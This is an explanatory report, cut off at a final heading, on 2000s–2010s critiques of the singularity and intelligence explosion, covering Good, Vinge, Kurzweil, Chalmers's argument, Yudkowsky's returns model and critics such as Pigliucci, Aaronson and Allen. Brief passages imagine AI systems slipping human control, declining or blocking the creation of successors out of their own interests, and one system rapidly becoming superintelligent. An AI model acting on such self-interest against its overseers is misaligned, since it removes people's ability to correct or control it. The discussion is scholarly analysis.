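# Critiques of the singularity and the intelligence explosion in the 2010s

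## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil claimed

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), breaks with all earlier history. Its best-known mechanism is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that machines better than people at designing machines would set off a rapid series of ever more intelligent ones. Between about 2008 and 2018, popular science writers, engineers and philosophers criticized both ideas, arguing that the defenders never said how anyone would build a thinking machine in the first place, that self-improvement would not become a runaway process, and that "singularity" had too many meanings to explain anything.

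The ideas that critics challenged came mostly from Good, from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. All three expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but their claims differed, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

General AI means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. A single system that could fill in a tax return, read an X-ray and learn a new trade would qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, did not qualify because it could only play chess.

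Superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the best human minds in nearly every field. An example would be a single system that outperforms the best humans in mathematics, law, engineering and diplomacy by as much as a modern chess program outperforms a grandmaster.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next round of improvements. For example, a system might rewrite the software that trains it so that the same computers produce a more capable successor, which then finds improvements its predecessor missed. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes this software loop from slower loops in chip technology and chip production, which require new factories before the next round can start.

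### Good's feedback loop

Good developed the idea of an intelligence explosion over several years, and others had similar ideas before him. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines would soon surpass human abilities, and might take control, to Alan Turing in 1951. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, added the mechanism: once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows.

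*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gives Good's most concrete picture of the process. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than ever before, a much weaker claim than growth without limit. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably would not. If it did, people would get fast translators and enormous reference libraries but little inspired work.

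The paper that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge (1993) and Kurzweil both reprinted its central passage, which goes in four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
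4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's argument depends almost entirely on the words "even better" and "unquestionably". His definition guarantees a machine that designs better than any human engineer. A runaway also needs two things the definition does not guarantee: the machine must be able to design something better than itself, and each successor must take less time to arrive than the one before. Good treated these as obvious. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with the missing premises written out. Good also started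 with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, whereas later versions usually start with general AI and rely on repeated self-improvement to reach that level.

Good held that designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and he offered a theory of how assemblies of neurons work as a step towards that. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess what later machines would be like, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

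### Vinge's limit on prediction

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, used the word in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and in a 1986 novel. He thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity.

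Vinge's fullest statement was a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

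Vinge thought any of four routes might lead to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building pure AI, because it starts from a mind that already works.

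Vinge also quoted Good's loop in the paper and agreed that new intelligences would produce still newer ones on ever shorter time scales. But he used the word "singularity" for the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speeds would, in his view, be as different from people as people are from animals. He had noticed the effect among his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable almost at once.

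In Vinge's account, how much people can foresee beyond the singularity depends on the kind of mind that emerges. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something different in kind. He pointed out that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, might never arrive at a human insight. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought that reflecting on it gave people their best guesses about the world afterwards. So he did not claim that this world would be completely unpredictable, although people often attribute that claim to him.

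Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong, perhaps because single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, or because Roger Penrose and John Searle, two well-known opponents of machine thought, had the better argument. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would manage to automate the design work needed for further improvement. There would be very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Few writers on either side made predictions this definite. Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching, such as automation taking over higher and higher jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner, but these are much weaker because ordinary technical progress would produce both.

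### Kurzweil's trend line

Kurzweil started from graphs. His law of accelerating returns, set out in a 2001 essay of the same name, holds that information technology improves exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of his 2005 book, uses lily pads on a lake to illustrate how such growth surprises people. The pads double in number every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

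Kurzweil's argument rests on his claims that the pace at which fundamentally new technical approaches arrive doubles every decade, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. From the first rate, he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. A rate that doubles every ten years doubles ten times in a century, so each century would bring 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much progress as the one before. The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure "progress" on such a scale.

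Kurzweil's forecasts come from extending trend lines of this sort. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that hardware equivalent to a human brain must perform about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that this much computing would cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expected brain scanning to supply the software, with effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Together these would produce human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, and he has since held to 2029. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will multiply their own intelligence by merging with what they have made.

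AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed Kurzweil's reasons for dating the singularity to 2045 and found mostly an extrapolation of hardware, together with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. On Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world was already spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation when he wrote. At that price, a year's spending of $10¹¹ buys 10²⁵ calculations per second, the raw capacity of a billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. On this reading, the date marks a quantity of computing power rather than the moment when machines begin to redesign themselves.

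The term "singularity" fits an exponential trend poorly. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. An exponential curve has no such point, because its value on any given date is finite. Kurzweil acknowledged this in *The Six Epochs*. He meant a rupture as seen by people who had not enhanced their own minds and could no longer keep up.

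Kurzweil also adopted both older ideas. He wrote that machine intelligence would have access to its own design and improve itself in an ever faster cycle, which is Good's loop. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom a calendar year would be like a millennium. One of their first inventions would be a way to become more intelligent still. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders find it hard to see beyond. This is close to Vinge's wall, but Kurzweil also gave the singularity a date. Readers who learned about the subject from him therefore encountered a feedback loop, a limit on prediction and a trend line as a single idea.

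Each of these claims could be true without the others. A feedback loop could begin long after computers had stopped getting cheaper. Computers could also keep getting cheaper for a century without a loop, if human engineers did all the designing. And one superhuman machine might make the future unpredictable even if it never improved itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a defender of the intelligence explosion, sorted the claims into separate schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and argued that their strong forms contradict one another.

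### How the idea reached the public

Kurzweil did most to spread the term "singularity", with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, founder of the X-Prize competitions, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited private institute that ran a ten-week graduate programme and short courses for executives. By then the term could refer to management training as well as to a claim about machine design.

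Magazines for engineers and for general readers took up the argument in very different tones. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* treated it as a problem about economic growth. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas but speeds up as a larger economy explores more of them, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a sceptical interview on a *Scientific American* blog, introduced Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes preposterous things and compared him to a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. Much of the popular criticism had this tone. It was aimed at a movement as much as at an argument, and readers could easily finish it without learning Good's four steps.

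### A test of explanatory work

Without a standard for what counts as explanatory, the complaint that "singularity" explains nothing is merely dismissive. This report counts a concept as explanatory if it picks out an event that people could recognise, names a mechanism, or yields a prediction that rival concepts do not make. Neither the critics nor the defenders adopted this standard, and some of them might have preferred another.

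In nuclear physics, "critical mass" meets all three criteria. The event is a self-sustaining chain reaction. The mechanism is that each splitting atom sets off, on average, at least one more. The prediction is that a somewhat smaller lump of the same uranium, in the same shape and surroundings, will not sustain the reaction. "The digital age" meets the criteria poorly because nobody can say what day it began, the phrase identifies no cause, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

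The test applies to concepts, not to forecasts. A forecast that uses a vague word can still turn out correct, and Kurzweil could be right about 2029 for poor reasons. Conversely, Good's dates of 1978 and "within the twentieth century" both passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing but doesn't change the strength of the four steps he set out in 1965.

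## The case that an intelligence explosion would follow from general AI

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to supply the reasons that Good's argument left out. He numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which one was false. He used "singularity" to mean only Good's intelligence explosion, not rapid or unpredictable change in general.

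The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard Chalmers lecture on the singularity in New York, complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers read too much science fiction. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper, ran 26 commentaries on it. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered those that engaged with his argument. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, and only three of them had discussed his premises in detail.

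Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. The lowest is at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly what general AI means. The next, which he called AI+, is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The highest is superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be general AI before long, unless something defeats it.
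2. If there is general AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something defeats it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after, unless something defeats it.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something defeats it.

Chalmers meant within centuries by "before long" and within decades by "soon after". He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades of writing, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he did not base these figures on hardware trends.

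A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war that set technology back a century would count. Chalmers deliberately defined the term narrowly, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

### Why general AI should be possible

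Chalmers's main argument for the first premise concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in that its parts interact according to laws, as those of every other organ seem to, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation would behave roughly as a person does, so it would be general AI.

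Several critics reject one of these steps. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use such processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle holds that a machine that perfectly imitates human behaviour might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that produces superintelligent results will change the world whether or not it understands them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made a similar point with chess programs, which pursue their goals effectively without being conscious. These replies leave only the objection that a non-physical mind directs the brain in ways nobody can reproduce. Chalmers saw little evidence for this view, though he did not consider the matter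 settled.

The symposium also raised more practical doubts about emulation. *The singularity* (2012), by the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, stressed that neurons keep adapting to new situations and so are not fixed components. Chalmers answered that a simulation could include the chemistry behind this adaptation, which would add detail but raise no new problem of principle. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex for anyone to emulate in time. Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else mattered inside the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted that these estimates were "not science". The first premise depends heavily on this generous timetable, because Plotnitsky's objection would be much harder to answer if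 Chalmers had promised general AI by 2030.

Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it is to evolve would have to live on such a planet. Chalmers thought there were partial answers, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, but the objection persuaded him to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role in his reply and rest the first premise mainly on emulation.

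### From human level to something better

The second premise depends on how people build the first general AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is a likely example, since its designers can usually refine it or train it for longer. Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers noted that it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at sex does not give people more intelligent children.

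Brain emulation has the same limitation. Making an emulation more accurate cannot make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. The route that best supports the first premise gives no direct support to the second, which became a bigger problem once Chalmers gave less weight to the evolutionary argument. He answered that emulation would help researchers find an extendible method. They could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but it means that getting from general AI to AI+ would require further research of unknown length.

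An opponent could also say that human intelligence is at a limit, either because nothing can be much more intelligent or because people cannot build anything that is. Chalmers found this unlikely, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest possible level of intelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported the third premise with a version of Good's loop. The first AI+ exceeds its makers in intelligence by some amount δ. It creates a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that system does the same, and enough steps add up to superintelligence. This works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption.

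The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a series that starts at human level reaches superintelligence in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

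According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out shrinking steps, since each system in the series must exceed its maker by at least δ. This answers McDermott's formal point, but a definition cannot guarantee that such a system will exist at every stage, and Chalmers agreed that a critic could still question that.

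McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise requires only a small extension, and that he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods. He thought that even if intelligence did level off, greater speed might produce much of the same effect. A machine that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be far beyond any human being.

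Chalmers offered little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example was Alan Turing, whose greater design ability let him design a computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". This suggests that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. But Turing's computers were not more intelligent than Turing, so the example doesn't show that intelligent designers produce still more intelligent designers.

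A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody that illustrates the problem. Suppose a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the parody's argument probably fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because human brains have limits. He noted that a defender could reply that AI design differs in these respects. That reply is reasonable, but it requires evidence about AI design that Good's four steps do not contain.

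The argument can also succeed or fail depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three machines score 100, 110 and 121, each is 10 percent better than the last, but on a logarithmic scale the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers required a scale that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity at all, Chalmers gave a second version that does not mention it. Take some specific capacity, such as programming ability. Let G(x) be the score of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x could create. The capacity is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

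- People can create a system that scores higher than they do, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
- From then on, if one system's G is some multiple of another's, its G′ is at least the same multiple of the other's G′.

Suppose people build a machine that scores δ times as high as they do, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1. By the second condition, the machine's G′ is at least δ times theirs. People could build something with the machine's score, so the machine can build something that scores at least δ times as high as itself. After n generations the score is at least δⁿ times the human one, so the score grows without limit as long as the second condition holds.

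An explosion in programming ability would matter only if it also brought other abilities, such as skill at science. Chalmers expected some of these links to hold but called their extent an open question. This version of the argument avoids disputes about the word "intelligence", but its second condition is still the proportionality thesis, applied to programming. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) later argued that Chalmers's defence, like Bostrom's, rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

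### What could stop the process

Shrinking returns would show that the third premise is false. Defeaters leave the premises standing and stop the process anyway. Chalmers allowed four kinds:

- Disasters. A global war or a technological accident could end progress before general AI or AI+ arrives, and AI systems might cause a disaster themselves.
- Shortages. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, although Chalmers expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.
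- Reluctance. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines. AI+ systems might also decline, perhaps because they realize that successors would not serve their interests.
- Prevention. Governments might block the work by legal, financial or military means, and existing AI+ systems might block later ones.

Chalmers thought reluctance and prevention were the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating better successors could overcome both, but probably only if it came first. Otherwise, other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

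The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) argued in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that Chalmers's reasoning "proves both too much and too little". According to Prinz, if superintelligence is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably already appeared somewhere and created many simulated worlds. Simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people, so we are probably simulated ourselves, and our creators will probably destroy us before we can threaten them.

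Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientists leave computers running overnight, and would pose little danger to their creators. He also noted that destruction is a defeater, so he could accept Prinz's forecast and keep his own conclusion. The reply is fair, but it shows that the conclusion is a weak forecast, since someone who is certain that a catastrophe will come first can accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence.

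### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument might depend on it. A year later, Yudkowsky (2013) addressed almost exactly that subject in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The report treated intelligence as something a system can invest. The system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then use the improved thinking to do the same again. The outcome depends on how much its thinking improves each time.

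He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Engineers use the letter k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of an explosion depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI in these terms:

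| Return on reinvestment | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 ("fizzle") | The easy improvements run out, and each further gain costs far more than the last | Self-improvement soon stalls |
| k slightly above 1 ("combustion") | AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains and grows exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some time to react |
| k far above 1, with short delays ("explosion") | AI can improve its own design, which human researchers have never been able to do | One system or a group of them quickly becomes superintelligent |

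Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion and drew much of his evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He concluded that better minds had not required exponentially more effort or hardware. He also argued that natural selection was an external process that improved our ancestors at a roughly steady pace, whereas an AI could use each improvement to help find the next.

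This is some evidence against a fizzle, but it is far from conclusive. It concerns the work natural selection did over millions of years, and Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty for engineers is almost certainly different. He also listed cases that point the other way, such as computer chess, where exponential increases in computing power produce only steady gains in playing strength. He concluded that no single law covers all such cases, and he conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

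Even so, the report improves on Good's version in several ways. Yudkowsky thought the argument could start from a far less capable machine than Good's ultraintelligent one. The machine would have to be good at building AI but could be poor at other things, such as charming people. He thought that an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, working faster and on more problems at once than human researchers, would be enough to start an explosion if one is possible. His best guess was that a considerably less capable AI would be enough, though it would have to be much better than existing programs that optimize other programs.

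Good had called the explosion unquestionable, while Yudkowsky treated it as one of three possible outcomes. To choose among them, he suggested that each side write down a curve relating effort to improvement and state which historical facts would prove the curve wrong. The same approach exposes a weakness in Kurzweil's trend line. Human engineers produced the past rate of improvement in chips, so there is little reason to expect the same rate once much faster machines take over the work.

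The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. He distrusted abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases and preferred to reason from past changes in economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that people who reason this way choose different historical comparisons and get different answers. Both complaints are fair. Yudkowsky could not measure the quantities he cared about most, and he presented the growth curves as an open problem.

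### A conditional without a date

If Chalmers's argument is sound, superintelligence will follow general AI within decades, provided that people build general AI by a method they can improve or soon find such a method, that the proportionality thesis holds for enough generations, and that nothing defeats the process.

Chalmers's argument does not specify how to build general AI. He listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubted only the last. He also acknowledged that every route had proved surprisingly difficult and that researchers had repeatedly been too optimistic.

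Chalmers's argument gives no firm date, but its loose timetable does exclude some slow routes to superintelligence. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because IQ scores and human culture were already improving and would reach superintelligence eventually. Chalmers answered that a rise of three IQ points per decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. Because the argument sets no firm date, general AI could arrive long after 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted, without refuting it. If general AI arrived in 2029, it would confirm Chalmers's first premise but leave the proportionality thesis untested.

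## The objection that nobody had said how general AI would be built

Chalmers's first premise is that people will build general AI, but he admitted he did not know how. Many critics thought this made the rest of his argument pointless. They believed that building a machine with human abilities was the hardest step, and that defenders of the argument took it for granted. Some claimed only that faster computers would not be enough. Others forecast that general AI was a century or more away, which requires much more evidence.

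### Pigliucci on Chalmers and Kurzweil

When Pigliucci attacked Chalmers's New York lecture in 2009, he interpreted the argument as starting from the rapid growth of computing power. He wrote that extrapolating a trend is a bad way to make predictions unless one understands its cause, and that nobody understands what causes intelligence. He also complained that Chalmers gave no positive reason for any of his premises and left the audience to prove them false.

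Pigliucci suspected that AI had progressed slowly because human intelligence is not algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. He argued that machines could not be lacking power or speed, since they already had far more of both than the human mind and were still nowhere near intelligent. In a postscript he denied that his view of intelligence was mysticism and said he meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers.

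His evidence was weaker than he supposed. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 performed fewer than 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second on the standard benchmark, less than a fifth of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain. Anyone who accepted that estimate would not have expected a thinking machine by then, even with perfect software. Still, a faster computer only runs the same programs faster.

In *The Singularity, Again*, a post on the Philosophy of Brains blog, Richard Brown replied that Pigliucci had misunderstood Chalmers's argument. Brown had heard the same lecture and could not recall whether Chalmers used the word "extrapolation", but he was sure that the argument did not depend on it. He said it rested on Chalmers's case from evolution and on the hope of an extendible method, such as artificial evolution guided by humans.

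Brown was right about what Chalmers argued, and Chalmers gave reasons for each premise in the paper he published the next year. But "artificial evolution" covers a large family of methods. Anyone using it must decide what to vary, what environment to put the candidates in and how to score them, and must then show that available computers could finish the job in a reasonable time. The argument from evolution gives some reason to think that a workable method exists, but it doesn't settle any of those choices.

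Two years later Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, criticized a reprint of the opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Most of his objections concern the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil's charts combine events as different as the formation of the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art, and Pigliucci thought Kurzweil had picked them to produce a trend. Pigliucci also denied that biological evolution has been accelerating and that technology continues it in any logical sense. He accepted that one can plot the speed of microprocessors, but doubted that anyone can measure "technological change" as a whole.

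Pigliucci ended with what he called a possible knock-down argument, modelled on the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens. If intelligent species tend to reach a singularity, and the universe then "wakes up", as Kurzweil put it, why has no other species already woken it? This is a fair question about the last of Kurzweil's six epochs. It has little bearing on how hard it is to build general AI on Earth, because a civilisation could have general AI and never spread across its galaxy.

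One reader told Pigliucci that he had successfully argued "only against the silliest person in the room" and had left the intelligence explosion untouched. Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room. In the same discussion, he came closest to objecting that nobody had said how general AI would be built. He said that advocates of uploading a mind to a computer had not done nearly enough work, in philosophy of mind or in cognitive science, to begin to show that it was possible, though he did not call it impossible in principle. He drew a comparison with silicon-based life, which is far from obviously possible because silicon has a much narrower chemistry than carbon, and he thought people should be as cautious about minds made of other materials. This is a reasonable demand for evidence, but it does not show how long the work would take.

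### Computing power and easier questions

The psychologist Steven Pinker remarked in 2008 that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that magically solves problems. Running a chess program on a computer a thousand times faster would let it look further ahead, but would not enable it to understand French.

Few defenders believed that hardware alone would produce general AI, and both Chalmers and Kurzweil treated software as a separate problem. Pinker's remark is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's dates than to his list of what general AI requires. Those dates rested mostly on hardware trends, and late software would delay general AI even if hardware were already cheap.

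The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more careful version of the objection in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He had just read Kurzweil's book and liked much of it. He thought a singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humanity survived long enough, but he doubted it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300.

Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem clearly, know exactly what would count as a solution, and still have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. He thought that "How can we build a human-level AI?" depended on many such questions, and that nobody knew how to answer those either. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of them could not have said beforehand how far off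 the proof was.

Aaronson also described trying, at the age of twelve, to write an AI program in BASIC that would learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He finished the user interface and the part that split sentences into words, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. Critics thought the singularity's defenders had left the same gap in their plans.

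Later he studied machine learning at Berkeley and programmed a team of football-playing robots at Cornell, which taught him little about the nature of intelligence. He thought the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He rejected the assumption, common among both enthusiasts and critics, that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within a lifetime. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for sudden surprises.

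Aaronson's guess does not follow from his main reason. If even the best researchers cannot tell how far away a solution is, they cannot tell that it is centuries away. He offered the number reluctantly, as an impression.

### Allen and Greaves's three routes

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the objection most fully in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that a singularity might one day occur but thought it would be "a very long time coming", and they disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045.

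*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, includes long extracts from both sides. Allen and Greaves first objected that the law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future rates, not a law of physics, and that such claims "work until they don't". They also pointed out that a singularity requires better software as well as better hardware, since running today's programs faster would not make them more intelligent. To write that software, people would first need a scientific understanding of human thought, which they had barely begun to acquire.

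AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), an outline of the essay, sets out three ways in which the software might arrive:

- People might come to understand the brain in detail and write programs that work on the same principles. Allen and Greaves thought this would need a massive acceleration of neuroscience, and they saw no sign of one.
- They might copy a brain without understanding how the whole of it thinks. Even a very good scan would leave out how the parts behave, and knowledge of that was not growing exponentially either.
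- They might build something equivalent to a brain from scratch. AI research seemed far from doing this and did not seem to be speeding up.

The essay's main evidence about the neuroscience route was that science advances irregularly, whereas chips improve on a schedule. Long periods of laboratory work lead to an occasional insight, which may force researchers to revise what they thought was settled. Two such insights that nobody could have predicted from a trend line were neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself) and long-term potentiation (a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons after repeated activity).

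Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison used to argue against copying the brain. Programmers who want to simulate how a bird flies in various conditions need more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because they also need to know how the parts work together. In the same way, a map of every neuron and connection would not show what the neurons do.

The neuroscientist David Linden argued that the singularity was far off because understanding of the brain grows only linearly. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, Cannon (2011) accepted Linden's estimate but doubted that it mattered, since people might need only to scan the brain's processes in enough detail and reproduce them in a computer.

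Copying a brain may not require a theory of thought, but it does require a good theory of neurons, and Allen and Greaves were right that a scan alone would not supply one. A clockmaker can copy a clock gear by gear without knowing why it keeps time, but only because the clockmaker already knows that a gear's size and number of teeth matter and its colour does not. Neuroscientists did not have a complete list of which properties of a neuron matter.

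As for building from scratch, they thought existing AI programs were too brittle, failing as soon as a task moved outside the narrow range their designers had planned for. One of their examples was the inference that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, which any child can make without being told. In *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agreed that AI was brittle but suspected that by the time a program could make that inference, general AI would probably not be far away. He also thought Allen was too concerned with reproducing human intelligence. The bird comparison has a similar weakness, because engineers who want to carry passengers across an ocean do not need to simulate a bird.

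### The complexity brake

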